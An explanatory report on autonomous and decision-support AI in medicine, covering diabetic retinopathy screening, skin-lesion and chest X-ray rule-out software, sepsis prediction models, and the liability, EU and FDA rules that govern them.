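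Research in working clinics has mostly measured whether more people get their eyes examined. In a Stanford programme, the share of patients with a yearly eye examination rose from 65.2% to 72.8% in clinics that used the software, HCPLive reported. At Johns Hopkins, testing among Black patients rose by 12.2 percentage points in clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points in those without it, according to Optometry Times' *Study explores use of autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease*. A later study there, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), followed 3,745 adults referred to the hospital's eye institute by a primary care clinician or after an AI test. At-risk patients were more likely to attend if their clinic had an AI programme. The researchers adjusted for medical and social differences between the groups but did not assign patients at random.

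Faster results may help. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* covers 2,243 patients in the San Francisco Bay Area, where results took up to seven days when people read the photographs and no more than 48 hours when the software did. The maker designed the product to give an answer before the patient leaves the room, which is much faster than 48 hours.

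KFF Health News reported that nearly a quarter of about 700 examinations at another group of clinics were positive. That is the rate expected from the trial's accuracy figures if about 20% of patients have the disease, which is close to the rate among trial participants whom the researchers had not selected for high blood sugar. This is only a rough check, and patients who were wrongly cleared can't be identified from the positive rate or from attendance figures. To count missed cases, a programme has to give a full eye examination to some of the patients with negative results.

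### The promise to accept liability

Abràmoff has said publicly that the company accepts liability for the software's diagnoses. At an AMA meeting, he argued that doctors are liable for their diagnoses, so a company claiming that its AI does a specialist's work must "assume liability" as well (Robeznieks, *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*). *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this as a contractual arrangement in which the manufacturer carries liability instead of the clinician, and calls it innovative but exceptional.

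Such a contract protects the clinic that signs it. Whether a patient can claim against the maker depends on negligence and product liability law. Abràmoff's statement also leaves open how large a claim the company could pay, and who would have to prove that the software, rather than the photograph, was at fault.

He was endorsing a position the AMA had already taken. In a summary of its policy, the AMA (2019) wrote that developers of autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis" and "must accept this liability", through insurance and in their agreements with users. Under the policy, anyone who forces doctors to use a system, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, should be liable for the harm. The policy also opposes payment for products whose contracts forbid users from discussing flaws or injuries, and this stance would help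 a clinic that has to explain an error to a patient.

The AMA's members benefit when liability moves to someone else, and its policy binds no court or company. The policy's wording covers less than it may seem to. The table shows how the policy applies to five things that could go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Who should be liable under the AMA's wording | What the clinic still has to do |
|---|---|---|
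| The photographs are good and the software misses retinopathy | The maker | Tell the patient and arrange care |
| Staff test someone who already has a diagnosis of retinopathy | Probably the clinic, since the FDA did not authorise this use | Check each patient against the intended use |
| The software detects disease and nobody sends the referral | The clinic | Send referrals and follow them up |
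| The software cannot read the photographs and nobody arranges another examination | The clinic | Refer the patient |
| The patient has glaucoma, which the software does not look for | Unclear | Explain that the test covers one disease |

So the maker takes responsibility for the AI's reading, and the clinic remains responsible for everything before and after it. The clinic's part is familiar medical work, but patients can easily drop out of care at those stages.

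The AMA's other policies fit less well with a machine that diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution put to the AMA's private practice section, reprints a policy that there should generally be a "qualified human" able to override an AI's output, "with few exceptions". The policy defines this person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Many primary care doctors could not grade a retinal photograph, so IDx-DR is either one of the exceptions or a breach of the policy. The same text would let patients ask for a further review by a licensed clinician. For retinal photographs, that usually means seeing an eye specialist, a visit the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

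In June 2026 the AMA went further and adopted the principle that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The new policies deal mainly with decision support and insurers' coverage decisions, so they may not be aimed at retinal screening. But the AMA has not withdrawn its earlier policy on autonomous systems, so it now holds both that the makers of such systems should be liable for the systems' mistakes and that AI should not decide autonomously. Its statements have long tended toward the second position. At the meeting where Abràmoff spoke, for example, its board chair told the audience that machines in health care were not acting alone.

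### A billing code and little use

US clinics bill insurers using numbered codes that the American Medical Association approves. Since January 2021, code 92229 has covered retinal imaging that software interprets, so a clinic can bill for the test even if no doctor has read the images. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, set a national payment of $45.75 for the test in 2023, according to the law firm Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*.

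Few clinics have used the code. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the records of almost five million people with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. AI accounted for 0.09% of eye examinations, according to a news report on their work, *Doctors rarely use AI-assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy*. Just under 5% of patients had eye imaging of any kind, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, though some later accounts give that figure for AI screening.

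Insurance claims also suggest low use. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues found 14,133 paid AI services among 16 million adults with private insurance between 2018 and 2023. One heart test accounted for 10,575 of these, so at most 3,558 were billed under the retinal code. Manatt counted 104,769 people who received any AI service through Medicare in 2023, and retinal screening was among the five most common types.

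These figures stop at 2023, although Zhang and colleagues published theirs in July 2026. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but some may seldom use it. Uptake may have risen a good deal since 2023, but this can't be determined from the claims published so far.

Low payment is the most common explanation, but it cannot be the whole one. Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening* recounts how Medicare's administrators rejected an AMA committee's recommended value and regional contractors then set lower rates. At $45.75 a test, a clinic that tests ten patients a week takes in about $24,000 a year to cover the camera, the software and staff time. Yet Lee, Lieng and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in Remote Retinal Imaging Utilization and Payments in the United States*, found that retinal photography with remote reading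 grew rapidly between 2011 and 2020 even as insurance coverage for it declined.

The demands on a clinic's time and space probably matter as much. In the trial, about a third of patients needed more than one set of photographs and nearly a quarter needed eye drops, which can keep a room occupied for half an hour. A practice with spare rooms and staff can manage this more easily than a small one. This would also help explain why *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices* found medical AI to be much more common in richer, urban areas with teaching hospitals, although that study covers all kinds of device. Digital Diagnostics has tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which might lower the cost for poorer clinics but not the time needed.

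National organisation may make the largest difference. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, in Retinal Physician, describes how England has had a national eye screening programme for people with diabetes since 2003, while the United States has no central programme. Each US practice has to buy the camera, train staff and find a specialist who will take its referrals. These accounts hardly mention doctors' resistance to autonomous diagnosis. Most clinics still did not use the product after the FDA had authorised it, the AMA had approved a code and the maker had accepted liability.

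### Whether other diagnoses could follow

This delegation was easier to accept because the software looks for one disease in one type of image, and doctors already agree on what should follow each result. These limits make errors easy to define and count, so the maker can estimate how many cases its software will miss and insure itself accordingly. Other companies have repeated the approach for the same disease. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a rival product, AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients.

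Breast screening has the same three features, but radiologists still read every mammogram in the European programmes. One difference is that in Sweden the software would replace a reading that every screened woman already gets, whereas in US primary care IDx-DR adds a test for people who often get none. Missing 13% of cases is easier to defend when most of them would otherwise be missed. The argument for IDx-DR would be much weaker in a country where nearly everyone with diabetes already has expert screening.

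The woman with the cough is even further from meeting these conditions. She has a symptom, whereas the IDx-DR trial excluded people who reported blurred vision, floaters or lasting loss of sight. Her CT scan could show infection, heart disease or cancer outside the lung, and a finding of "no nodule" would not explain why she is coughing. Her next step depends on her history as well as the scan. A maker could accept liability for missed nodules, but someone else would still have to find the cause of her cough.

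## Skin lesions and chest X-rays: AI that rules out disease without a doctor

When IDx-DR clears a patient, nobody checks her photographs. Other companies sell software mainly for rule-out, which means using a test to declare disease absent with no further review, so that specialists have fewer cases to look at. In Europe, DERM does this for skin lesions and ChestLink for chest X-rays. Most of the patients whose disease IDx-DR misses might never have had an eye examination otherwise. But a dermatologist or radiologist would normally look at every one of these skin lesions and X-rays, so rule-out removes a check that patients already have.

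### How rule-out works, and whom it misses

In its simplest form, the software gives each image a score for how likely disease is, and clears everyone who scores below a threshold. Clearing someone with cancer is much worse than sending a healthy person to a specialist, so the maker sets the threshold low enough for almost every cancer to score above it. Many healthy people also score above it and still have to see a specialist, so a lower threshold saves less work.

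The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, has published figures for DERM. According to its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), 6% of people whom GPs refer urgently for suspected skin cancer have it. DERM's sensitivity was 97% in data from its maker, Skin Analytics, and the company's economic model assumed a specificity of 42%. With those figures, 10,000 such patients divide as follows.

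| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software clears the patient | 18 | 3,948 | 3,966 |
| Software sends the case to a dermatologist | 582 | 5,452 | 6,034 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The software clears 40% of the patients, and about 99.5% of those clearances are right. About one in 220 of the patients it clears has cancer. Skin Analytics advertises the same 99.5%, but the figure is less impressive than it looks, because clearing these patients at random would be right 94% of the time.

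NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports over 650,000 urgent referrals in 2023/24. If DERM assessed three-quarters of them, about 880 people with cancer would get an all-clear each year.

Dermatologists miss cancers too, so the software does not leave all of those 880 people worse off. In one study that NICE considered, dermatologists who saw patients in person found 93.8% of cancers. At that rate they would miss 37 of the 600 cancers in the example, twice as many as DERM. But a flaw in DERM would affect patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one dermatologist's patients.

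### From the GP's referral to the discharge letter

Hospitals in England are supposed to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days of an urgent referral. In 2023/24, 120,000 people with suspected skin cancer waited longer. According to a 2021 national report, the English NHS had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies.

At a hospital that uses DERM, a nurse, healthcare assistant or photographer takes pictures of the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM cannot assess about a quarter of lesions, including those on palms, soles and nails or under hair, and a dermatologist deals with these. DERM labels each remaining lesion as benign or as one of several cancers or pre-cancers. An NHS dermatologist looks at the pictures of any lesion labelled cancer or pre-cancer and decides what to do. A patient whose lesion is labelled benign leaves the urgent pathway and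 receives the result with advice on when to seek help again. On Liu and Liu's scale, DERM gives advice (A1) about the lesions it labels cancer or pre-cancer and takes delegated action (A3) on those it labels benign.

A patient whose lesion is labelled benign still does not know what she has. DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion, and clinical experts told NICE that someone with an inflammatory skin disease might just move from the urgent queue to the routine one. A dermatologist could have diagnosed and treated that patient at the first appointment.

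### The second read

In DERM's early years, a person usually checked the lesions it cleared. Skin Analytics contracted consultant dermatologists to give them a "second read", and any case they doubted went back to the hospital's own dermatologists. In December 2022 the British Association of Dermatologists (BAD) argued in a public letter that a consultant had to confirm every benign result, and that AI had no legal remit to triage these patients independently. Skin Analytics replied in its *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) that it had taken legal advice and knew of no legal obstacle. It said it had introduced the second read to reassure hospitals and intended to remove it over the following year.

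NICE cites a study at two NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals) in which second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. Few of those patients can have had cancer, since the same study found none among 1,783 people whom the newer version of DERM had marked for discharge. NICE's assessors estimated that a professional's review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would mean finding 18 more cancers among the 10,000 patients in the example. If second readers overturned discharges as often as in the study, hospital dermatologists would have to look at roughly 100 extra cases for each additional cancer found.

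Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* gives lower figures of about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 for a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals. Even 900 appointments for 18 cancers might be too many if patients with undiagnosed cancer are waiting for those appointments.

The second read also helped to show how often DERM missed cases, and that is harder to replace. Skin Analytics explained in 2022 that it calculated DERM's sensitivity by following up patients whose discharge a dermatologist had overturned. Without a second read, as with IDx-DR, a missed case comes to light only if somebody connects a later diagnosis with the earlier all-clear, which leaves much less evidence on whether removing the second read was safe.

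NHS England advises hospitals to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but it does not say how much evidence that confidence requires. Skin Analytics interprets the phrase as referring to how well staff photograph lesions and exclude unsuitable ones, and regards DERM's accuracy as settled.

### What NICE allowed, and what dermatologists want

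The NICE committee's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), was more cautious, calling for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. Some of those involved then complained that NICE had not followed its own procedure, and a resolution panel agreed. The panel relied on the committee's existing findings, including that DERM would miss no more cancers than a dermatologist looking at the same lesion. It concluded that, under the correct framework, these findings justified using DERM while evidence was collected.

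In May 2025 NICE therefore recommended DERM for three years, with conditions. Skin Analytics has to arrange the research and confirm each year that it is on track. Hospitals should monitor accuracy, and a healthcare professional should review the results of people with black or brown skin. NICE had little evidence on these patients. One of the main studies included nobody with black skin, and in another only 1% of participants had black skin. Patients must also give informed consent before a hospital uses AI on their lesions. The committee's lay members would have preferred to see a dermatologist in person.

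The BAD still recommended that "all patients should have some input from a dermatologist" until there is more evidence, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. Two months later, in the British Association of Dermatologists' *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), the head of its AI working party said the profession was keen to see whether AI could safely reduce the number of referrals. In 2022 the association had based its objection partly on a claim about the law, which would have kept the decision with consultants however well the software performed. By 2025 it was open to changing its position if the evidence was good.

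That evidence may be slow to arrive. According to the update notes to NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, in March 2026 NICE downgraded a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology (dermatologists working from pictures) from essential to helpful. The gaps it classes as essential are DERM's effect on workload and its accuracy in people with black or brown skin. NICE considers the existing evidence on comparative accuracy good but indirect. That is a fair description, but the BAD's members would find a direct comparison most persuasive.

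### DERM's results in hospitals

One hospital department in north-west England compared DERM's results from its first three months there with laboratory results. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that DERM found 95.3% of cancers, while dermatologists found 88.5%. DERM also raised more false alarms, with 46.5% of its positive results correct, compared with 62.1% of the dermatologists'.

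The company's own figures call for more caution. In a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) examined the two-trust study that found no cancers among those 1,783 people. DERM assessed only about three-quarters of the 14,500 cases, and the study did not break down the reasons the rest were left out. More worryingly, recorded cancers in Birmingham fell from 15.9% of cases to 8.0% after a software update, and also fell sharply in West Suffolk. An update cannot change how many patients have cancer, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that the study counted many patients in the later period as healthy because they were still waiting for a biopsy. If so, some of the 1,783 people with no recorded cancer may have had one.

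The software also does worse on melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, than it does overall. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes a company study of a newer version, DERM+, on lesions that doctors had already decided to biopsy. DERM+ identified 93.7% of 126 melanomas, missing about eight. It cleared only 24.4% of the harmless lesions, but these had all looked suspicious to a doctor.

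Results from hospitals where DERM discharges patients without a doctor appeared this month. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and her colleagues followed 8,391 patients at two sites, as HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports. When asked, 86% of patients consented to an autonomous decision. DERM discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, and dermatologists discharged about another quarter after reviewing pictures. The researchers estimated that this saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with seeing everyone in person. They described missed cancers as rare and found no harm in the follow-up available, but HealthDay gives neither the number of missed cancers nor the length of follow-up. Some skin cancers grow slowly, so a short follow-up could miss the harm they cause.

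Saving clinicians' time has not reliably shortened patients' waits. In *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, Carson, Fleming and colleagues compared waiting times at 24 trusts before and after the trusts introduced AI triage. They found no consistent improvement in the share of patients who waited over 28 days, which fell at some trusts and rose at others. A hospital where the main delay is in biopsies or surgery would gain little from faster triage.

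The NHS is expanding the scheme anyway. On 7 October 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 trusts in South East England would use DERM from autumn 2026, and forecast that they would save 13,500 consultant hours a year. The strongest argument for DERM is that it seems to find cancer about as well as dermatologists do. There is much less evidence that it gets patients seen sooner, although that argument persuaded many of its supporters.

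### ChestLink and the normal chest X-ray

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It issues a final report on its own when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. In *Who moved my scan?*, Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) regret this limit, because software that also reported on diseased lungs under supervision could learn from those cases. But the limit also makes ChestLink a rule-out product, whose only dangerous error is reporting a diseased chest as normal.

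Two studies tested this kind of AI on chest X-rays that radiologists had already reported. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) used X-rays from four hospitals in the Copenhagen area. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) used X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland.

| | Copenhagen hospitals | Oulu primary care |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,529 | 9,579 |
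| Share with disease or other findings | 72% | 52% |
| X-rays ChestLink cleared | 130 (9%) | 1,701 (18%) |
| Cleared in error | 10 | 9 |
| Errors as a share of clearances | 1 in 13 | 1 in 189 |

ChestLink's sensitivity was above 99% in both places, yet its all-clear was far less reliable in Copenhagen. Most of the hospital patients there had abnormal X-rays, so ChestLink cleared only a small number, and even a few misses made up a large part of them. The studies also counted errors differently. In Copenhagen, experts labelled every image afresh, while the Finnish team re-examined only the cases in which ChestLink's all-clear conflicted with the original report. The only critical error was among the ten in Copenhagen. The original radiologists' reports there had missed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays and about 6% of the critical ones, so ChestLink was safer than the original readings.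 Still, it would have relieved radiologists of fewer than one X-ray in five in Oulu and fewer than one in ten in Copenhagen.

In June 2020, two years before ChestLink was certified, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA about similar products. They thought the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous imaging AI without more rigorous testing and surveillance. They argued that many products had not been shown to work on varied patients and scanners, and that the FDA should wait until radiologists had more experience with AI that they supervise. The gap between Copenhagen and Oulu supports the first argument, because a hospital that relied on the Finnish figures would badly misjudge how often to trust an all-clear. The second would have kept autonomous products off the US market indefinitely, and both organizations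 represent radiologists, whose work those products would do.

The two societies have since become more open to the idea, and their position is close to the BAD's current one. In January 2024 they issued a statement with their Canadian, European and Australasian counterparts, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, which covers how to monitor a tool's safety in use and how to judge whether it is suitable for autonomous use.

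### What EU law requires

The certificates of DERM and ChestLink show that regulation allows full autonomy for healthcare AI, at least for rule-out, although Raz and colleagues write that it is forbidden. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, diagnostic software belongs at least to class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. ChestLink is in class IIb and DERM in class III. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess products in all three classes, with more scrutiny in the higher ones. The rules do not require a clinician to check each result. In 2022, DERM was only in class IIa under older UK rules, and its manufacturer already maintained that it could work without a clinician.

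Article 14 of the AI Act also requires makers of high-risk AI such as this to design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against automation bias, override its results and stop it. The EU has postponed this duty for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not apply to hospitals in England, but it will matter to Skin Analytics. In June 2026 the company presented DERM Zero, a class III product that assesses ordinary smartphone photos without a clinician, in Amsterdam (Skin Analytics, 2026).

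Raz and colleagues point out that the Act leaves unclear how hospitals should carry out this oversight. But two parts of Article 14 suggest that a hospital can oversee a rule-out service as a whole without anyone reviewing each case. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's "level of autonomy", a phrase that would make little sense if the article ruled autonomy out. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera, the article generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have written a similar rule for medical devices but did not.

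Another part counts against discharge without a doctor, because it requires that an overseer be able to override or reverse the result "in any particular situation", and a dermatologist cannot reverse a discharge she doesn't know about. But an overseer can have the power to intervene in any case without having to examine them all. A hospital could meet this requirement by letting staff take a patient off the automated pathway and by giving every discharged patient a quick way to ask for a dermatologist.

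So oversight of the whole service can probably satisfy Article 14, provided it can detect when the software starts to fail. This is difficult for one hospital alone. If a hospital discharges 4,000 patients a year through DERM and a dermatologist rechecks a random 200 of them, she should expect to find about one missed cancer, assuming DERM misses one in every 220 discharges. If DERM became twice as likely to miss cancer, she should expect to find about two, and she could not tell that increase from chance. If 18 hospitals pooled the same checks, they would expect about 16 missed cancers a year at the usual rate and 33 at double that rate, a difference large enough to act on.

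A cheaper check would be to match DERM's discharge records against England's national cancer registry to see which cleared patients later received a cancer diagnosis. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists the registry as a possible source of data. This check would cover every cleared patient, but it could take years to reveal a problem, so the random rechecks would still be needed. The hospital also needs someone with the authority to switch the software off, and enough dermatologists to take back the 40% of cases it had been clearing.

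## Sepsis alerts and the US rules on what doctors must be shown

When DERM or ChestLink clears a patient, no doctor looks at the case. A sepsis alert only warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. US law exempts some software of this kind from FDA review if doctors can check the reasons for its advice. Hundreds of American hospitals used one sepsis alert for years before independent researchers measured how often it was right.

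### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software, which hospital staff use to write notes, order tests and read results. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a formula that gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes and triggered an alert if the score was high enough. Hospitals had good reasons to want a warning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates.

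Epic's model was proprietary, so researchers had little public information about it. Epic replied to critics in 2021 that hospital administrators could see the formula and its inputs, and that it published accuracy data on its customer website (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). Hospitals still had only Epic's own data on how well the score worked.

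In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, comparing its scores with which patients developed sepsis. The results below count a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
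| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right. Even the correct alerts often gave doctors no new information, since only 183 of the 843 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. On those figures, staff would have had to assess 38 patients with alerts to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

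The Michigan researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. They found 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but a warning is most valuable in the cases they overlook. Antibiotic orders were also among its inputs, so a doctor's own suspicion of sepsis could raise the score that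 was meant to alert her. Singh did not dispute Epic's calculations, but said that the two sides had defined sepsis differently and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

An administrator who studied the formula might have noticed the antibiotics and become suspicious, but she could not have worked out from it that the model would miss two-thirds of cases at her hospital. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Singh also argued that Epic deserved more scrutiny than other developers because it sold its own models while controlling which outside software could run in its records.

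### The second version

Other hospitals got very different results with the first version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests, from slightly worse than chance to good. Some of the better figures may mislead. A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults found that the model looked accurate if researchers included scores from after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when clinicians already suspected it (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)).

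Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

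| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The new version was more accurate than the old one at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. So the main criticism of 2021 no longer applies to it. The 0.63 figure doesn't describe what Epic sells today, although more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, by Epic's count. The second was running at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals.

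False alarms remain a problem, because a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

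The variation between hospitals matters as much as the average. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than the intended 40% of cases, and if Emory had used Michigan's 14, its staff would have had many more false alarms. Without running its own test, a hospital can't know whether its threshold misses too many cases or raises too many false alarms.

### How Duke divided the work

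Duke University's hospital in North Carolina built its own system, Sepsis Watch, and launched it in November 2018. The hospital had already tried an automatic alert, but it appeared over 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled it 86% of the time. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the new system worked in the emergency department.

1. Every hour, a machine-learning model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from her record.
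2. An iPad app shows patients with a score above 60% in red, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis in black.
3. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, which helps with patients who are getting worse, checks the app and phones the emergency physician in charge of each patient on the list.
4. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment. The nurse may not diagnose sepsis or start treatment herself.
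5. If the physician agrees that treatment is needed, the nurse follows the patient in the app until every recommended step is complete.

Colleagues phoned the physicians, who did not see the app. About four in five of the calls about high-risk patients were false alarms.

The Duke team did not try to explain individual scores. They pointed out that experts often disagree about who has sepsis, and that doctors use blood tests every day without knowing how the laboratory produces the results. Instead, they tried to earn trust by involving clinicians in choosing the threshold and showing them cases the model had caught or missed. They also ran the system silently for three months before launch and had an outside board monitor its safety. Staff received a one-page sheet called "Model Facts", based on drug labels. It gave the model's accuracy and intended use, with warnings that the model had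 not been tested in intensive care and did not give reasons for its scores.

Doctors still asked nurses why the AI had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a WIRED article. Nurses also upset the usual order between the two professions when they phoned senior doctors to suggest a diagnosis.

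In *Repairing Innovation*, their ethnography of Sepsis Watch, Elish and Watkins describe how nurses used what they knew about the emergency team's schedules and developed ways of presenting a warning that doctors would accept. They call this "repair work". Sendak and colleagues add that clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. Under the written procedure, the nurse phoned and the doctor decided. As in the hospitals Strauss studied, the two had to work out the rest themselves, including what made a call worth the doctor's attention.

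Duke's innovation institute says the hospital has since doubled its compliance with the sepsis treatment steps due within three hours (Duke Institute for Health Innovation). The organisation that built the system made this before-and-after comparison, which does not measure survival. The nurse also chased up treatment, so the improvement may owe as much to her as to the model. Clinicians had told the team at the outset that most failures came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses.

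### An exemption that depends on the doctor

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision support software that meets four criteria from the definition of a medical device.

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
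3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

Software that marks nodules on a CT scan fails the first criterion, even if it comes with a good explanation of its results. For software that works from written records, most of the argument is about the fourth criterion.

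Congress in effect let the doctor stand in for the regulator. A doctor can safely use a blood test she does not understand because a regulator has checked that it is reliable. Software that meets the fourth criterion needs no such check, because the doctor is supposed to notice when its advice is wrong. The scheme makes sense as long as either the regulator checks the product or the doctor checks its advice. Patients are at risk when the regulator leaves the checking to the doctor and the doctor assumes that someone has already tested the software.

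The fourth criterion also depends on what the maker intends. A product can qualify by displaying its reasons, even if the doctors who use it are too busy to read them. A score can also be inaccurate when the reasons given for it are good. For example, software could correctly show that it flagged a patient for her fast pulse and high temperature, even if seven out of eight of its alerts were wrong.

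### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The statute leaves much open, so the FDA publishes guidance on how it interprets the four criteria. The guidance is not binding, but companies plan their products around it. The September 2022 version was strict. Critics, including Senator Bill Cassidy, who now chairs the Senate's health committee, said it added conditions that Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. An industry group petitioned the FDA in February 2023 to withdraw the guidance. The agency refused in January 2025, defending positions it relaxed a year later (National Law Review).

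The new version appeared on 6 January 2026.

| Criterion | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Software that analyses a pattern or signal from monitoring equipment is a device | Same rule, with a clearer account of what a "pattern" is |
| 2. Medical information | Software works with information such as test results and guidelines | Same basic requirement |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Software should offer more than one option and should not support time-critical decisions | The FDA will tolerate a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate; one passage on time-critical decisions remains |
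| 4. Reviewable basis | The professional can review the basis independently | Same requirement, with new wording on time-critical decisions |

The largest change concerns software that offers only one diagnosis or treatment. Such software is still technically a device, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules against it if it meets the other three criteria and no other option is clinically plausible. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. It gives a company less security than an exemption because the agency can change the policy.

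A sensible argument for the change is that when a patient's results point to one diagnosis, requiring software to list two more wastes the doctor's time and may mislead her. The critics also had a point about the statute, because the words "time-critical" do not appear in its four criteria. Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, gave a broader reason, which was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

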